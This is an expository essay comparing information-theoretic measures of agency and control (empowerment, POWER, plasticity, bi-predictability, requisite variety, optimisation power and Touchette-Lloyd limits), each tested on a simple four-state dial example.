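Empowerment can be infinite when movements are continuous. If a system could set a lever to any real number and read its position perfectly, the lever could carry unlimited information, because the number can have unlimited decimal places. Researchers therefore assume some noise or limit the strength of the actions, and the result depends on the assumption. When the assumed noise is already small, halving it adds about one bit for each independent direction of movement, even though the system hasn't changed.

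Subtracting noise also distinguishes empowerment from related ideas such as causal entropic forces, which Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed in 2013. These forces push a system towards states from which its possible future paths have the most entropy. This entropy doesn't distinguish paths the system could choose from paths that would result from chance. A raft at the top of some rapids has many possible futures, but if its paddle is useless, the person on board has almost no empowerment. Salge and colleagues see the principle as a simpler "proto-empowerment" that might arise from physics alone, without reference to an agent. They caution that this depends on a general law of maximum entropy production that nobody has derived.

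Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, reports that a generalised form of empowerment, with actions only at the first step, matches a version of causal entropic forcing in which an agent supplies the initial push. He also discusses the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent seeks as much variety as possible in its future actions and states. At each step its reward is

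α H(A|s) + β H(S′|s,a)

where s is the present state, S′ is the next one, and α and β are weights. H(S′|s,a) is the uncertainty that remains after the action, so with positive weights this principle adds the very noise that empowerment subtracts. Agents built on it can still look purposeful. They stay away from death, for example, because a dead agent has no further variety of action. But the formula would reward the raft for heading into the rapids, provided that it survived them.

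### Scores in the four-state world

The empowerment of a system in the four-state world depends on whether X is known when the channel is defined. If it is, each of the four turns leads to a different outcome and the capacity is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If it isn't, every turn is equally likely to lead to any of the four outcomes, and the capacity is 0. Partial knowledge gives a capacity between the two. Someone who knows only whether X is even can choose whether the dial ends on an even or an odd number, so the capacity is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues report a general proof that knowing more about the state of the world never lowers average empowerment.

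The last column of the table replaces the best possible mixture of actions with the system's own behaviour.

| System | Empowerment, X known | Empowerment, X unknown | Mutual information of actual action and outcome, X known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped machine | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Die | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Regulator | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mis-set regulator | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-random regulator | 2 | 0 | 1.549 |

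All five systems have the same empowerment because they turn the same dial. Empowerment depends on how the dial responds to each turn, not on how a system chooses a turn. A brick bolted to the dial would also have 2 bits of empowerment if someone listed the four turns as its possible actions.

One could defend the equal scores by comparing the stopped machine, which has four options, to a prisoner who never leaves an unlocked cell but still has the option to. This comparison assumes that the machine could have turned the dial, just as the prisoner could have walked out. If the machine's builder soldered the dial in place, the four turns are options for whoever might replace the controller, and calling them the machine's own needs a separate argument. Philosophers also dispute whether an agent needs alternatives.

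The zeros in the middle column also need a qualification, because they assume that the system chooses a turn without seeing X. The regulator evidently can respond to X, and one could treat its entire rule as a single action. There are four rules of the form A = k − X modulo 4, each of which always brings the dial to rest at k. A controller that could pick among these rules would have 2 bits of control over the outcome, even for someone who never sees X. This better describes what the regulator's mechanism makes possible, but it still doesn't distinguish the regulator from the mis-set regulator, which follows a different one of the four rules.

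### From possible to actual control

*Active Inference* distinguishes the control an agent could have from the control it believes it has, and it tests empowerment as a measure of agency in a simulation. The agent starts at the junction of a T-shaped maze. One arm has cheese at its end and the other has an electric shock, with their positions set by a fair coin flip. The agent can go left, go right, or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. It can't leave an arm after entering it, so its observations stay the same from then on. *Active Inference* gives the agent correct beliefs about the maze and computes empowerment from them.

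At the start the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. It has three actions, but left and right both lead to cheese or shock with equal probability, so they count as one action given what it can foresee. After it visits the cue, it knows which arm holds the cheese. Its three actions then lead to three different observations, and its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Inside an arm its empowerment is 0. The paper classes these values as intermediate, high and low agency, and uses the increase from 1 to 1.585 bits to argue that exploration raises empowerment.

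The arithmetic is correct and captures the sense in which knowledge is power, but it gives much weaker support to the labels. The same agent is labelled as having intermediate agency before it looks at a sign, high agency afterwards, and none once it gets its cheese. These are differences between situations, much like those between squares in the earlier maze. The simulation doesn't compare an agent with something that plainly isn't one, so it can't show that the measure can distinguish them.

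*Active Inference* borrows an example from Polani to show how preferences narrow an agent's options. A footballer in front of an open goal who wants to score has only one. The paper calls the control that remains under an agent's preferences its actual empowerment, and notes that this would always be 0 for an agent that loves cheese, since it is certain to visit the cue and then enter the right arm. The regulator also scores 0 in the last column of the table, because X determines its action. Using possible actions in the formula gives every system with the same options the same score, while the systems that pursue a goal most reliably score 0 if the formula uses actual actions.

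*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) defines empowerment using an agent's actual behaviour. The agent observes and changes its environment, and its actions depend on a language model and a prompt, which may include instructions, memories and earlier reasoning. Effective empowerment is the conditional mutual information between the agent's actions and what follows, averaged over the states the agent meets while following its own policy. It is not a channel capacity, because it is not maximised over possible action probabilities. The paper proposes it as a proxy for an agent's capability, on the grounds that an agent with a higher value steers the future more strongly and, if rewards are spread uniformly, has a higher expected reward.

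This reasoning fails in the four-state world, where the die scores 2 bits and the regulator 0. If the wanted outcome is equally likely to be any of the four positions, all five systems reach it in a quarter of rounds on average, so the die's higher score brings no extra reward. Randomness again produces a high score because effective empowerment in this example equals H(A|X), on which the die also scored highest.

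Unlike the five machines, a language model agent can read its task and change its behaviour to suit it. Among agents that do this well, effective empowerment might correlate with success. But an agent that picked at random from a menu of commands with distinct effects would also score highly, so interpreting a high score requires checking what the agent was trying to do.

### The influence problem

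Even when chance plays no part, empowerment counts every distinguishable result equally, regardless of its importance. A judge who can only acquit or convict has 1 bit of control over the verdict. A prisoner who can scratch ten letters on a cell wall has 26¹⁰ possible strings to choose from, or 47 bits, so by this measure he has far more influence than the judge.

The same thing happens in the dial example if each system also controls a small lamp with four colours, which it can see. Each system's empowerment with X known then doubles from 2 bits to 4, although it has no more control over the dial and the lamp doesn't matter to anyone. This is the influence problem, and subtracting noise can't solve it, because neither the scratches nor the colours are noise.

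In *Active Inference*, whether visiting the cue raises the agent's "agency" depends on whether the description of the maze includes the agent's position. A standard software version of the T-maze describes each observation by position, reward and context, which gives 24 combinations. The three actions then lead to three separate sets of observations from the start, if only because the agent ends up in different places, so empowerment is already at its maximum and visiting the cue can't raise it. *Active Inference* avoided this by designing a simpler maze with four observations.

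The paper suggests computing empowerment only over observations that the agent has preferences about. In the standard maze, that would mean the reward alone, which would restore the rise from 1 bit to 1.585. It would also exclude the coloured lamp for any system indifferent to colour. However, someone would first have to establish what the system prefers, so the measure would no longer be task-independent. And if the prisoner cares deeply about what he writes, his empowerment would again be 47 bits.

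Economists met the same difficulty when they tried to measure freedom of choice. In 1990 Pattanaik and Xu set out three conditions for ranking menus of options by the freedom they offer. Menus with only one option all offer equal freedom. A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone. Adding the same new option to two menus never changes how they compare. They proved that the only ranking that satisfies all three conditions is by the number of options. Because any two single options are equal, adding the same third option to each gives two equal pairs. Continuing this way makes all menus of the same size equal and ranks larger menus above smaller ones.

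In a world without chance, empowerment also ranks situations by the number of options, because it is the logarithm of that number. The theorem therefore shows what one must accept to use empowerment as a measure of freedom. Amartya Sen objected that counting options ignores their value. If only the number mattered, three ways of being executed would offer as much freedom as three careers.

The condition about adding options is open to doubt for a different reason. Suppose one traveller can go only by train and another only in a blue car, so neither has any choice. If both are then also offered a red car, the first gains a different way to travel and the second gains only a different colour of car, yet the condition requires their menus to remain equal. Someone who rejects this result needs a measure of how different two options are, or of how much the difference matters, and Shannon's quantities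 measure neither.

### Control along the way

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) raise objections to empowerment that would apply even if every outcome mattered equally. They want to measure how much power an agent in a formal decision problem has over its future. Their counterexamples are small diagrams of states and arrows, but everyday cases have the same structure.

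A guard walks from a central post to either of two gates and must then return to the post. The guard's n-step empowerment from the post is 1 bit when n is odd, because the guard could be at either gate, and 0 when n is even, because the guard is always back at the post. It therefore alternates between these values as n grows and has no limit.

Other counterexamples concern choices on the way to a destination. Suppose a traveller chooses between two towns for the first night and two others for the second. On one route network, each first-night town leads to only one of the second-night towns. On another, each leads to both. Empowerment is 1 bit for each night on both networks. But a traveller who prefers the left town on the first night and the right town on the second can have both on the more flexible network, which may be impossible on the other. Empowerment depends only on where the traveller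 could be after n steps, so it doesn't capture how the choices combine.

Turner and colleagues accept that one could repair this by computing the capacity from actions to entire paths. The rigid network would then offer 1 bit and the flexible one 2. They prefer a definition built on how well an agent could do across many goals:

POWER(s,γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s,γ) − R(s)]

R is a reward for each state, drawn at random from some distribution, and E is the average over these random rewards. V* is the total reward that the best policy collects from state s onwards, with a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent doesn't control where it starts, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, an agent in a dead end has a POWER of 1/2,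 the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

POWER is an average reward, not a number of bits, but it gives sensible results for the guard and the traveller. It doesn't by itself solve the influence problem. If every string of letters has an independent reward, the prisoner can almost always find one worth nearly 1, while the judge, who has only two verdicts, averages 2/3. If all strings carry the same reward, the prisoner's average falls to 1/2. Choosing the distribution of rewards therefore involves a judgement about what matters, but that judgement is at least visible. Turner and colleagues point out that a distribution that rewards only the dead end gives the dead end the most POWER.

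Like empowerment, POWER does not depend on the controller, because it uses the best possible policy whether or not the agent would ever find it. Turner and colleagues mention that there is a policy under which a person picks the winning lottery numbers, but it seems wrong to say that this person has the power to win. The panel with 100 buttons raises the same problem for empowerment. Its user gets the full bit without knowing which button works, and would still get it if there were a million buttons.

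Their remedy is to replace the best policy with the best one the agent knows. Formally, this is a function that takes a reward and returns the policy the agent would follow. In the four-state world, with X known and a uniform random reward for each outcome, the best policy earns 4/5 on average, the expected highest of four draws. None of the five systems changes its behaviour when the rewards change, so each averages 1/2. A person who could see X and was told the rewards would average 4/5. The regulator still gets the same score as the stopped machine, but now for a reason that bears on agency, since neither can take up a new goal.

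### A motive for agents

Defenders of empowerment can answer much of this criticism by pointing to its original purpose. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) explains that empowerment was meant to serve as an intrinsic motivation, a reason to act that doesn't depend on an external reward. Animals can't calculate how each movement affects their chances of having offspring, so evolution gives them simpler drives, such as avoiding pain. A drive to keep one's influence over the world might unite several others, including the drives to stay healthy, to accumulate money and to lead a gang.

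A motive only has to rank the situations that one agent might get into, so it doesn't matter if the regulator and the stopped machine score the same. A score of 0 is informative here, since an agent that can no longer affect anything it senses is effectively dead, and an agent that seeks empowerment will avoid this without being told to.

Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid. The taxi can move, pick up a passenger or drop one off, and a fifth of its moves go in a random direction. Its 500 states vary with the position of the taxi, the location of the passenger and the destination. In the states they plotted, empowerment ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, or about 2.2 to 4.0 bits, with low values in the corners and high values in the centre. Although the taxi had no goal of carrying passengers, empowerment also rose near a waiting passenger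 and, with the passenger on board, near the destination, because picking up and dropping off are extra ways of affecting the world.

There is less evidence from living things. Salge and colleagues cite studies of a control task in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when it was high. They also mention the psychologist Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, which holds that people avoid situations where their actions seem to have no effect, and that being forced into them can harm mental health. Both are consistent with a drive for control, but neither separates the effect of empowerment, as measured in bits, from the ordinary wish to succeed. In their 2013 introduction, Salge and colleagues propose that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, and that evolution tends to increase it. They say that the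 research doesn't yet settle either hypothesis.

Empowerment also has an acknowledged weakness as a motive, which is that an agent seeking it won't go to the state someone wants if that state isn't highly empowered. In the T-maze, the agent would visit the cue and learn where the cheese is, but it would never eat the cheese because it is in a trap.

Given its original purpose, the 2005 proposal isn't undermined by the complaint that a brick on a dial would score 2 bits, but the complaint does apply to *Active Inference*, which Polani co-wrote and which argues that empowerment can serve as a metric of agency. An engineer can use empowerment to keep a robot from getting stuck without deciding whether the robot is an agent. Finding out whether the regulator is more of an agent than the stopped machine would require measuring something about what each does with the dial.

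## How much a system does influence and is influenced

A regulator turns a dial according to the dial's current position, whereas a stopped machine leaves it alone. Capturing this difference requires measuring influence in both directions, from the world to a system's actions and from those actions back to the world. Mutual information can't separate these directions because it is the same whichever variable came first.

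### Directed information

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times, and a parrot calls out each of the first nine results before the next toss. The calls and the tosses share 9 bits of information, one for each result called. The parrot has no influence on the coin, so all the shared information comes from the coin's influence on the parrot.

The original definition of empowerment avoids this confusion because the system chooses all its actions in advance. When a system reacts to what it observes along the way, mutual information mixes its influence on the world with the world's influence on it. Directed information separates the two:

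I(X → Y) = Σ I(X₁, …, Xᵢ; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁)

For each step i, the sum adds the number of bits by which the Xs up to that step reduce the uncertainty about the present Y, given the earlier Ys. The earlier tosses determine all the parrot's calls, so the calls add no information about the next toss, and the directed information from parrot to coin is 0. From coin to parrot it is 9 bits, one for each call. Massey and Massey proved in 2005 that the two directions always add up to the mutual information, provided that simultaneous steps count in only one of them.

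In *Directed Information*, Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to Marko's work in the 1960s and its present definition to Massey in 1990. Information theorists use directed information mainly to calculate the capacity of channels with feedback and memory.

Directed information accounts for the order of events, but it doesn't measure cause and effect. If a man takes his umbrella whenever rain is forecast, the directed information from umbrella to rain is positive unless the calculation conditions on the forecast.

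### Plasticity

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, use directed information for both sides of the exchange. In their setting, an agent is any rule that gives the probabilities of the next action from the history of actions and observations so far. An environment is a rule that does the same for the next observation. They define

plasticity = max I(O → A), taken over a set of environments

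empowerment = max I(A → O), taken over a set of agents

Here O is the sequence of observations and A the sequence of actions. If each set has only one member, there is nothing to maximise, and the formulas give the actual influence that a particular agent and environment have on each other. Abel and colleagues take this distinction between potential and actual influence from Capdepuy. They also extend directed information to run from any stretch of time to any other, so they can measure how plastic an agent was this morning or over its whole life.

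An agent has plasticity in a given environment exactly when, at some step, knowing its observations reduces the uncertainty about its action. Agents that always do the same thing, follow a preset sequence or choose entirely at random have none. Hadi (2026) describes a small experiment in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, a write-up of a talk by Abel. A learning program chose repeatedly between two slot machines, and Abel's team varied how often it chose at random. Its plasticity fell as the share of random choices rose, and reached 0 when every choice was random.

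A system can have plasticity, as the formula defines it, without learning. The regulator has 2 bits of plasticity in every round, although its rule never changes. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) therefore reports plasticity alongside a separate measure of how much the agent's internal settings change, to distinguish learning from reaction. Abel and colleagues suggest a variant that replaces the agent's actions with its successive policies. All five systems in the four-state world would score 0 on this variant because none of them changes its policy.

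### The mirror and the bound

An agent and its environment have the same mathematical form, since each is a rule that turns a history into probabilities for the next symbol. Swapping the words "action" and "observation" turns the definition of one into the definition of the other. An agent's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. If Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's influence on Bob equals Bob's sensitivity to Alice.

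The proof writes out the definitions and relabels them, so the result reflects how the terms are defined more than it reveals something about agents. In the abstract of the published version, Abel and colleagues modestly describe it as one measure with the direction of influence reversed.

Their other main result has more content. Over the same stretch of time, an agent's actual plasticity and actual empowerment can't add up to more than

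m = min(n log₂ |O|, k log₂ |A|)

where n and k are the numbers of observations and actions, and |O| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations and actions at each step. (The printed formula counts one step too few in each window, which would give a window of a single step a bound of 0.) By the theorem of Massey and Massey, the two quantities add up to the information that actions and observations share, and two sequences can't share more information than either contains. In the four-state world there are four actions, so the limit is 2 bits per round.

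Abel and colleagues illustrate the tension with a mouse in a corridor of rooms numbered 0 to n, each with a light and a lever. In room i, the lever sets the light with probability i/n, and otherwise a coin flip does. The mouse has no control in room 0 and full control in room n. To simplify, suppose the lever has two positions, on and off, and the mouse uses them equally often. In the middle room, the light matches the lever three-quarters of the time. Each observation of the light carries 1 bit, of which 0.19 bits come from the lever and 0.81 from the coin.

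However, those 0.81 bits are only what the mouse could respond to. A mouse that sleeps in room 0 has no plasticity. A mouse that always keeps the light on in room n has no actual empowerment, because it never varies the lever. Within the limits set by the rooms, a mouse's plasticity and empowerment depend on its behaviour.

The bound doesn't force a trade-off on an agent that is well below it. The stopped machine has 0 of both quantities, so it could gain either without losing the other. The bound also doesn't apply across different periods. Hadi reports that Alison Gopnik, a participant in the discussion, saw a common biological pattern here, in which young animals are very plastic and have little control, and adults are the reverse.

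### The conjecture

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if both quantities are above zero. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Abel (2025) explains the intuition that a system that cannot adapt only influences its surroundings, while one that cannot steer is only influenced by them.

In the four-state world, each system sees X, chooses A and then sees Y. The rounds are independent, so actual plasticity per round is I(X;A), and actual empowerment is I(A;Y|X). The last column uses the best possible policy instead of the system's own.

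| System | Actual plasticity | Actual empowerment | Potential empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped machine | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Die | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Regulator | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mis-set regulator | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Half-random regulator | 0.451 | 1.549 | 2 |

With actual empowerment as the measure, only the half-random regulator counts as an agent. The regulator doesn't, although it meets its target in every round. If it acted like the die in one round out of a hundred, it would meet its target less often, but its actual empowerment would rise from 0 to 0.076 bits and it would count as an agent.

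This is because the two actual scores always add up to H(A) here. The dial's starting position X and final position Y determine the turn A, leaving no uncertainty about it. I(A;Y|X) therefore equals H(A|X), and adding I(X;A) gives H(A). Plasticity is the part of the action's entropy that the situation explains, and actual empowerment is the rest. If the situation fully determines a system's action, its actual empowerment is zero.

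The verdicts look much better with potential empowerment. Both regulators and the half-random regulator pass, and the stopped machine and the die fail. But all five systems have the same potential empowerment, so only differences in plasticity separate the systems that pass from those that fail.

It therefore matters whether Abel and colleagues mean potential or actual empowerment, and their paper leaves this unclear. Their general definition of empowerment includes the maximum, and they discuss it in terms of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Both points favour potential empowerment. But the conjecture is about a single system, and their bound concerns a single agent in a single environment. Abel's post also defines both quantities without a maximum, and Hadi writes that the talk concentrated on the actual empowerment of individual agents. Actual empowerment seems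 more likely, but the paper presents the conjecture as speculation and defers a full analysis. The conjecture also doesn't specify an environment, although every agent has zero empowerment in an environment where its actions have no effect.

### Random action or unused options

Neither version is a good measure of influence. The regulator scores 0 for actual empowerment because its actions are entirely determined by its past observations. Every such system scores 0 under the definition of directed information, because anyone who knows its past observations also knows its actions, so the actions can't add information about what comes next. A chess program that always plays the same move in the same position has no actual empowerment over its games, even if it wins them all.

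Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, found this pattern when they computed policies that maximise plasticity. (Precup also co-wrote the paper with Abel.) They proved that a policy without randomness can always achieve the maximum of their step-by-step version of the measure. In a test environment with two states and two actions, the policy they computed had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. The policy with the most actual empowerment chose each action with probability 1/2 in one state, and with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 in the other.

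Noise can also increase plasticity, but this noise is in the surroundings instead of the agent. Lucas and Precup built a grid with two rooms. In one, the agent could choose where to go, and in the other every move took it to a random place. The agent that maximised plasticity went to the random room, where its actions had no effect, because that room gave it the most unpredictable observations to react to.

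Potential empowerment doesn't require the agent to act randomly, but that is because it ignores how the agent acts. A thermostat, for example, responds to the temperature, and switching the heating changes the temperature it later reads. Under the conjecture, every working thermostat is an agent if we use potential empowerment. If we use actual empowerment instead, a precise thermostat isn't an agent, but one with a loose contact that sometimes fails at random is. Some people will accept the thermostat as a very simple agent, but it is hard to see why anyone would accept only the faulty one.

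One way out is to let a system's actions vary with its goals. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig consider a robot that assists a person without knowing the person's goal. They treat the goal G as a random variable, drawn before the person starts to act, and define goal revelation as I(G;ξ), where ξ is the sequence of states that follows. They prove that

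I(G;ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ empowerment

The first inequality holds because the goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. The second holds because the person's actual behaviour is one of the policies that the maximum ranges over.

A controller in the four-state world could receive a target k, with all four targets equally likely, and always bring the dial to rest at k. It would have 2 bits of actual empowerment without any noise, because someone who knew X but not k couldn't predict the turn. The outcome would also reveal the target completely, so goal revelation would be 2 bits. The die would score 0 on goal revelation, because its outcome wouldn't depend on the target. Adding the coloured lamp to each system wouldn't change its goal revelation, provided the choice of colour didn't depend on the target.

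But goal revelation doesn't depend on success. If the controller always stopped the dial one place beyond the target, the outcome would still identify the target, and the score would still be 2 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that rearranging which outcome follows from which goal leaves the information unchanged, even if no goal is ever met. They conclude that guarantees have to start from the probability of attaining each goal, and they use these probabilities to derive a lower limit on goal revelation.

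The approach also needs a range of goals. The regulator has only one, so it still scores 0. This may be acceptable for a machine that can't take up a new target, but it is less acceptable for a bacterium that only finds food, since it would score 0 however well it did so.

### Worlds without chance

Abel and colleagues point out that every agent has a plasticity of 0 in an environment that contains no chance. The agent's past actions determine everything it has observed, so the observations add no information about its next action. If the disturbances in the four-state world followed a fixed cycle of 0, 1, 2, 3, the regulator would cancel them just as reliably, but its plasticity would fall from 2 bits to 0. A rat that learned its way through a maze with fixed walls would also have a plasticity of 0.

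Abel and colleagues think this is less strange than it looks, because a deterministic environment could not have turned out differently, so the agent has no alternative courses of events to respond to. They suggest thinking of plasticity as the capacity to adapt to interventions, in which an experimenter changes the environment. The set of environments would then come from the possible changes, which for the rat might be mazes with different layouts. However, their formula takes the highest score from any single environment. If every maze has fixed walls, the rat scores 0 in each, so the highest score is also 0. For the rat to score above 0, the set would have to include an environment that selects the maze at random.

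Their other remedy is to measure how observations influence the agent's beliefs or memories. They imagine an agent that can remember only its last five observations. By the seventh step it has forgotten some of what happened, so a deterministic environment may look random to it. Replacing actions with memories in the original formula isn't enough to capture this apparent randomness. If the rat also follows a fixed rule, its memories pass through a fixed sequence, and their entropy is 0. The remedy also needs different probabilities, based on what the agent can predict from its limited memory. Every measure of this kind raises the question of whose probabilities to use.

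The symmetry between agent and environment is another problem for the conjecture. Since an agent's plasticity is its environment's empowerment and vice versa, both quantities are above zero for the agent exactly when both are above zero for the environment. So if a sailor counts as an agent, so does the sailor's whole environment, including the sea. This is harmless in poker, where the environment is a second player. But Barandiaran and colleagues, whom Abel and colleagues cite in support of their starting point, require an agent to be the source of its activity in a way that its surroundings are not, and a symmetrical measure can't capture this difference.

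According to Hadi, Abel said that plasticity and empowerment are only part of an account of agency, and that they leave out goals, intentions and internal models. This suggests a weaker claim, that the two quantities are necessary for agency but not sufficient. This claim avoids the problem of the sea, but if it uses actual empowerment, it still excludes the chess program and the regulator.

### Bi-predictability

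Hafez and colleagues object that empowerment measures influence in one direction only, and they propose a single number for the whole interaction. They call it bi-predictability:

P = I(S,A;S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

S is the present state, A is the action and S′ is the next state. The numerator is the information that S and A together give about S′. P can't exceed 1/2 because the numerator is no larger than either H(S′) or H(S) + H(A), so it is at most half their sum, which is the denominator.

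In the four-state world, with X as the state and Y as the next state, P is 2/4, or 1/2, for the stopped machine, 2/6, or 1/3, for the die, 1.549/5.549, or about 0.28, for the half-random regulator, and 0 for both reliable regulators. Hafez and colleagues describe P as the efficiency of the coupling between a system and its surroundings, and they expect agency to lower it. In the abstract of another version of the paper, they attribute this "informational agency penalty" to responsive action. They don't offer P as a ranking of agency, which would be absurd because the stopped machine does nothing and gets the highest possible score.

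The reliable regulators' scores fit that expectation, but the die's doesn't, because the die doesn't respond to anything. Its P is below 1/2 only because the entropy of its rolls increases the denominator. Its score of 1/3 is also about what Hafez and colleagues obtained for their trained running robot, so P can't distinguish skill from chance.

Hafez and colleagues test for agency with a separate set of three conditions, which a lever moved by coin tosses could meet. In the four-state world, the die and the half-random regulator meet all three, but the reliable regulators fail because X determines their actions. Hafez and colleagues say language models have choice because they select their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the selection is. A model with its temperature set to 0, which always selects the most probable word, would therefore not be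 an agent.

They propose using P in practice mainly as an alarm. They disturbed the running robot in 168 trials, for example by changing gravity or adding noise to its sensors, and monitored P together with three related quantities: the uncertainty about the outcome given its causes, the uncertainty about the causes given the outcome, and the difference between the two. The combined alarm detected 89% of the disturbances, compared with 44% for an alarm based on the robot's reward. It was also faster, with a median delay of 42 measurement windows compared with 184. Any marked rise or fall in P counts as a warning, so the alarm can still work for the regulator despite its low score.

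The alarm can still miss a complete failure. If the regulator slips by one position and becomes the mis-set regulator, P is 0 before and after, and the other three quantities also stay the same. The readings would show a brief signal while the window contained rounds from both periods, then return to normal, even though the dial would now stop at 1 every time instead of 0.

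## Steering the world into fewer states

Empowerment scores a system by the variety of outcomes it could bring about. An older idea is that agents make outcomes less varied. A human body stays near 37 degrees in summer and winter, and a helmsman keeps a ship on one heading while wind and waves push it towards others. By this standard, the regulator in the four-state world scores high, because the dial starts at any of four positions and always comes to rest at 0.

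### Regulation and variety

In the 1950s the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made this idea central to cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In his account, disturbances can push an essential variable, such as body temperature, out of the range an organism can tolerate. A regulator responds to each disturbance to keep the variable within that range.

Ashby's law of requisite variety limits how well any regulator can do this. If a given action always turns different disturbances into different outcomes, as every turn of the dial does, then

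H(Y) ≥ H(X) − H(A)

The actions must therefore have at least as much entropy as the regulator removes from the outcome. Suppose a regulator could turn the dial only by 0 or 2 steps. It could move positions 0 and 2 to 0, and positions 1 and 3 to 1, but no rule would leave fewer than two outcomes. H(A) would be 1 bit, and 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome would remain.

Varied actions aren't enough, however. The die's actions have 2 bits of entropy, but the dial's final position is still as uncertain as its starting position.

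### Bits of optimisation

Ashby's law concerns how many outcomes remain, regardless of whether anyone wants them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky added preferences in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His measure takes four steps:

1. Rank all possible outcomes by the system's preferences.
2. Count those that rank at least as high as the actual outcome.
3. Divide by the total number of outcomes.
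4. Take the negative logarithm to base 2.

If one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the actual one, the system scores 10 bits. When some outcomes are more likely than others, step 3 uses the probability of doing at least as well with no optimiser present, instead of the share of outcomes.

Preferences also determine which uncertainty matters. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world is saved. Setting it correctly removes one bit of uncertainty, and the second law of thermodynamics requires that bit of entropy to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. Nobody cares about the photon, so setting the switch is a gain by anyone's preferences, even though total physical entropy hasn't fallen.

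In the four-state world, 0 is the wanted outcome and the other three are equally bad. An outcome of 0 is worth log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Any other outcome is worth 0 bits, because all four positions are at least as good. The regulator averages 2 bits, the half-random regulator 1.25 and the mis-set regulator 0. The die and the stopped machine average 0.5 bits each through luck, because the dial ends at 0 in a quarter of their rounds.

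Chance alone scores at most log₂ e, or about 1.44 bits, on average, however many outcomes there are and however finely someone ranks them. A system that averages 20 bits over many rounds isn't just lucky. One could also subtract the average score from chance, which gives the regulator 1.5 bits, the half-random regulator 0.75, the die and the stopped machine 0, and the mis-set regulator −0.5. Luck is harder to correct for in a single outcome, since someone who wins a lottery with a million tickets scores almost 20 bits.

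One reader of the post noted that a positive score can even be evidence against an optimiser. If every optimiser in some field achieves at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome suggests that none was at work, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 attempts. Another reader complained that the measure leaves out the number of trials, so someone who opens a lock by trying every key on a large ring scores the same as someone who knows the right key. Yudkowsky replied to a similar comment that effort depends on the method of search, and that he wanted to measure only how small a target the system had hit.

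### What a controller has to know

The person who knows the right key has information that the other person lacks. In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, published a theorem that connects a controller's information with the order it creates. They distinguish open-loop control, which works without observing the system, from closed-loop control, which responds to an observation. A hand brake is an open-loop control, and a thermostat is a closed-loop one. In the notation of the four-state world, the theorem is

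H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A)

The left side is the entropy that the controller removes. B is the most that any available action could remove without an observation, from any starting distribution. The proof that Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give in their longer treatment needs only a few steps:

1. Consider only the rounds in which the controller chose a particular action a. Within this group the controller did the same thing every time, so it could remove no more entropy than a blind controller: H(X|A = a) − H(Y|A = a) ≤ B.
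2. Averaging over all actions gives H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A) − B.
3. Knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty about the outcome, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A), and therefore H(Y) ≥ H(X|A) − B.
4. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives H(X) − H(Y) ≤ H(X) − H(X|A) + B. Since H(X) − H(X|A) is I(X;A), this is the theorem.

Each turn of the dial only rearranges the four positions, so B is 0, and a system must have a bit of information about X for every bit of entropy it removes.

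| System | Average bits of optimisation | Entropy removed | Information about X in the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped machine | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Die | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulator | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mis-set regulator | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Half-random regulator | 1.25 | 0.451 | 0.451 |

Luck and noise do not raise a system's score on entropy removal, and the half-random regulator scores between the die and the regulator. Entropy removal is the first measure so far that solves the randomness problem and still gives the regulator a high score for what it actually does.

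All five systems reach the theorem's limit exactly, but a system can also waste information. A machine that turned the dial by X steps would respond to X perfectly, yet the dial would end at 0 from even positions and at 2 from odd ones. The machine would use 2 bits of information to remove 1 bit of entropy. Touchette and Lloyd prove that when every action removes the same amount of entropy, a controller wastes nothing if and only if its actions and the outcomes share no information, meaning that the outcomes reveal nothing about what the controller did. This is why the dial looked disconnected in the regulator's record of actions and outcomes.

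Suppose there is also a fifth action, a reset that brings the dial to 0 from any position. A system that always used it would remove 2 bits of entropy with no knowledge of X. This is consistent with the theorem because adding the reset raises B from 0 to 2. Without the reset, anyone who saw 2 bits of entropy disappear could conclude that the system had 2 bits of information about X. Once the reset is available, the same observation does not show that the system had any information about X, even if the system is the regulator and never uses the reset.

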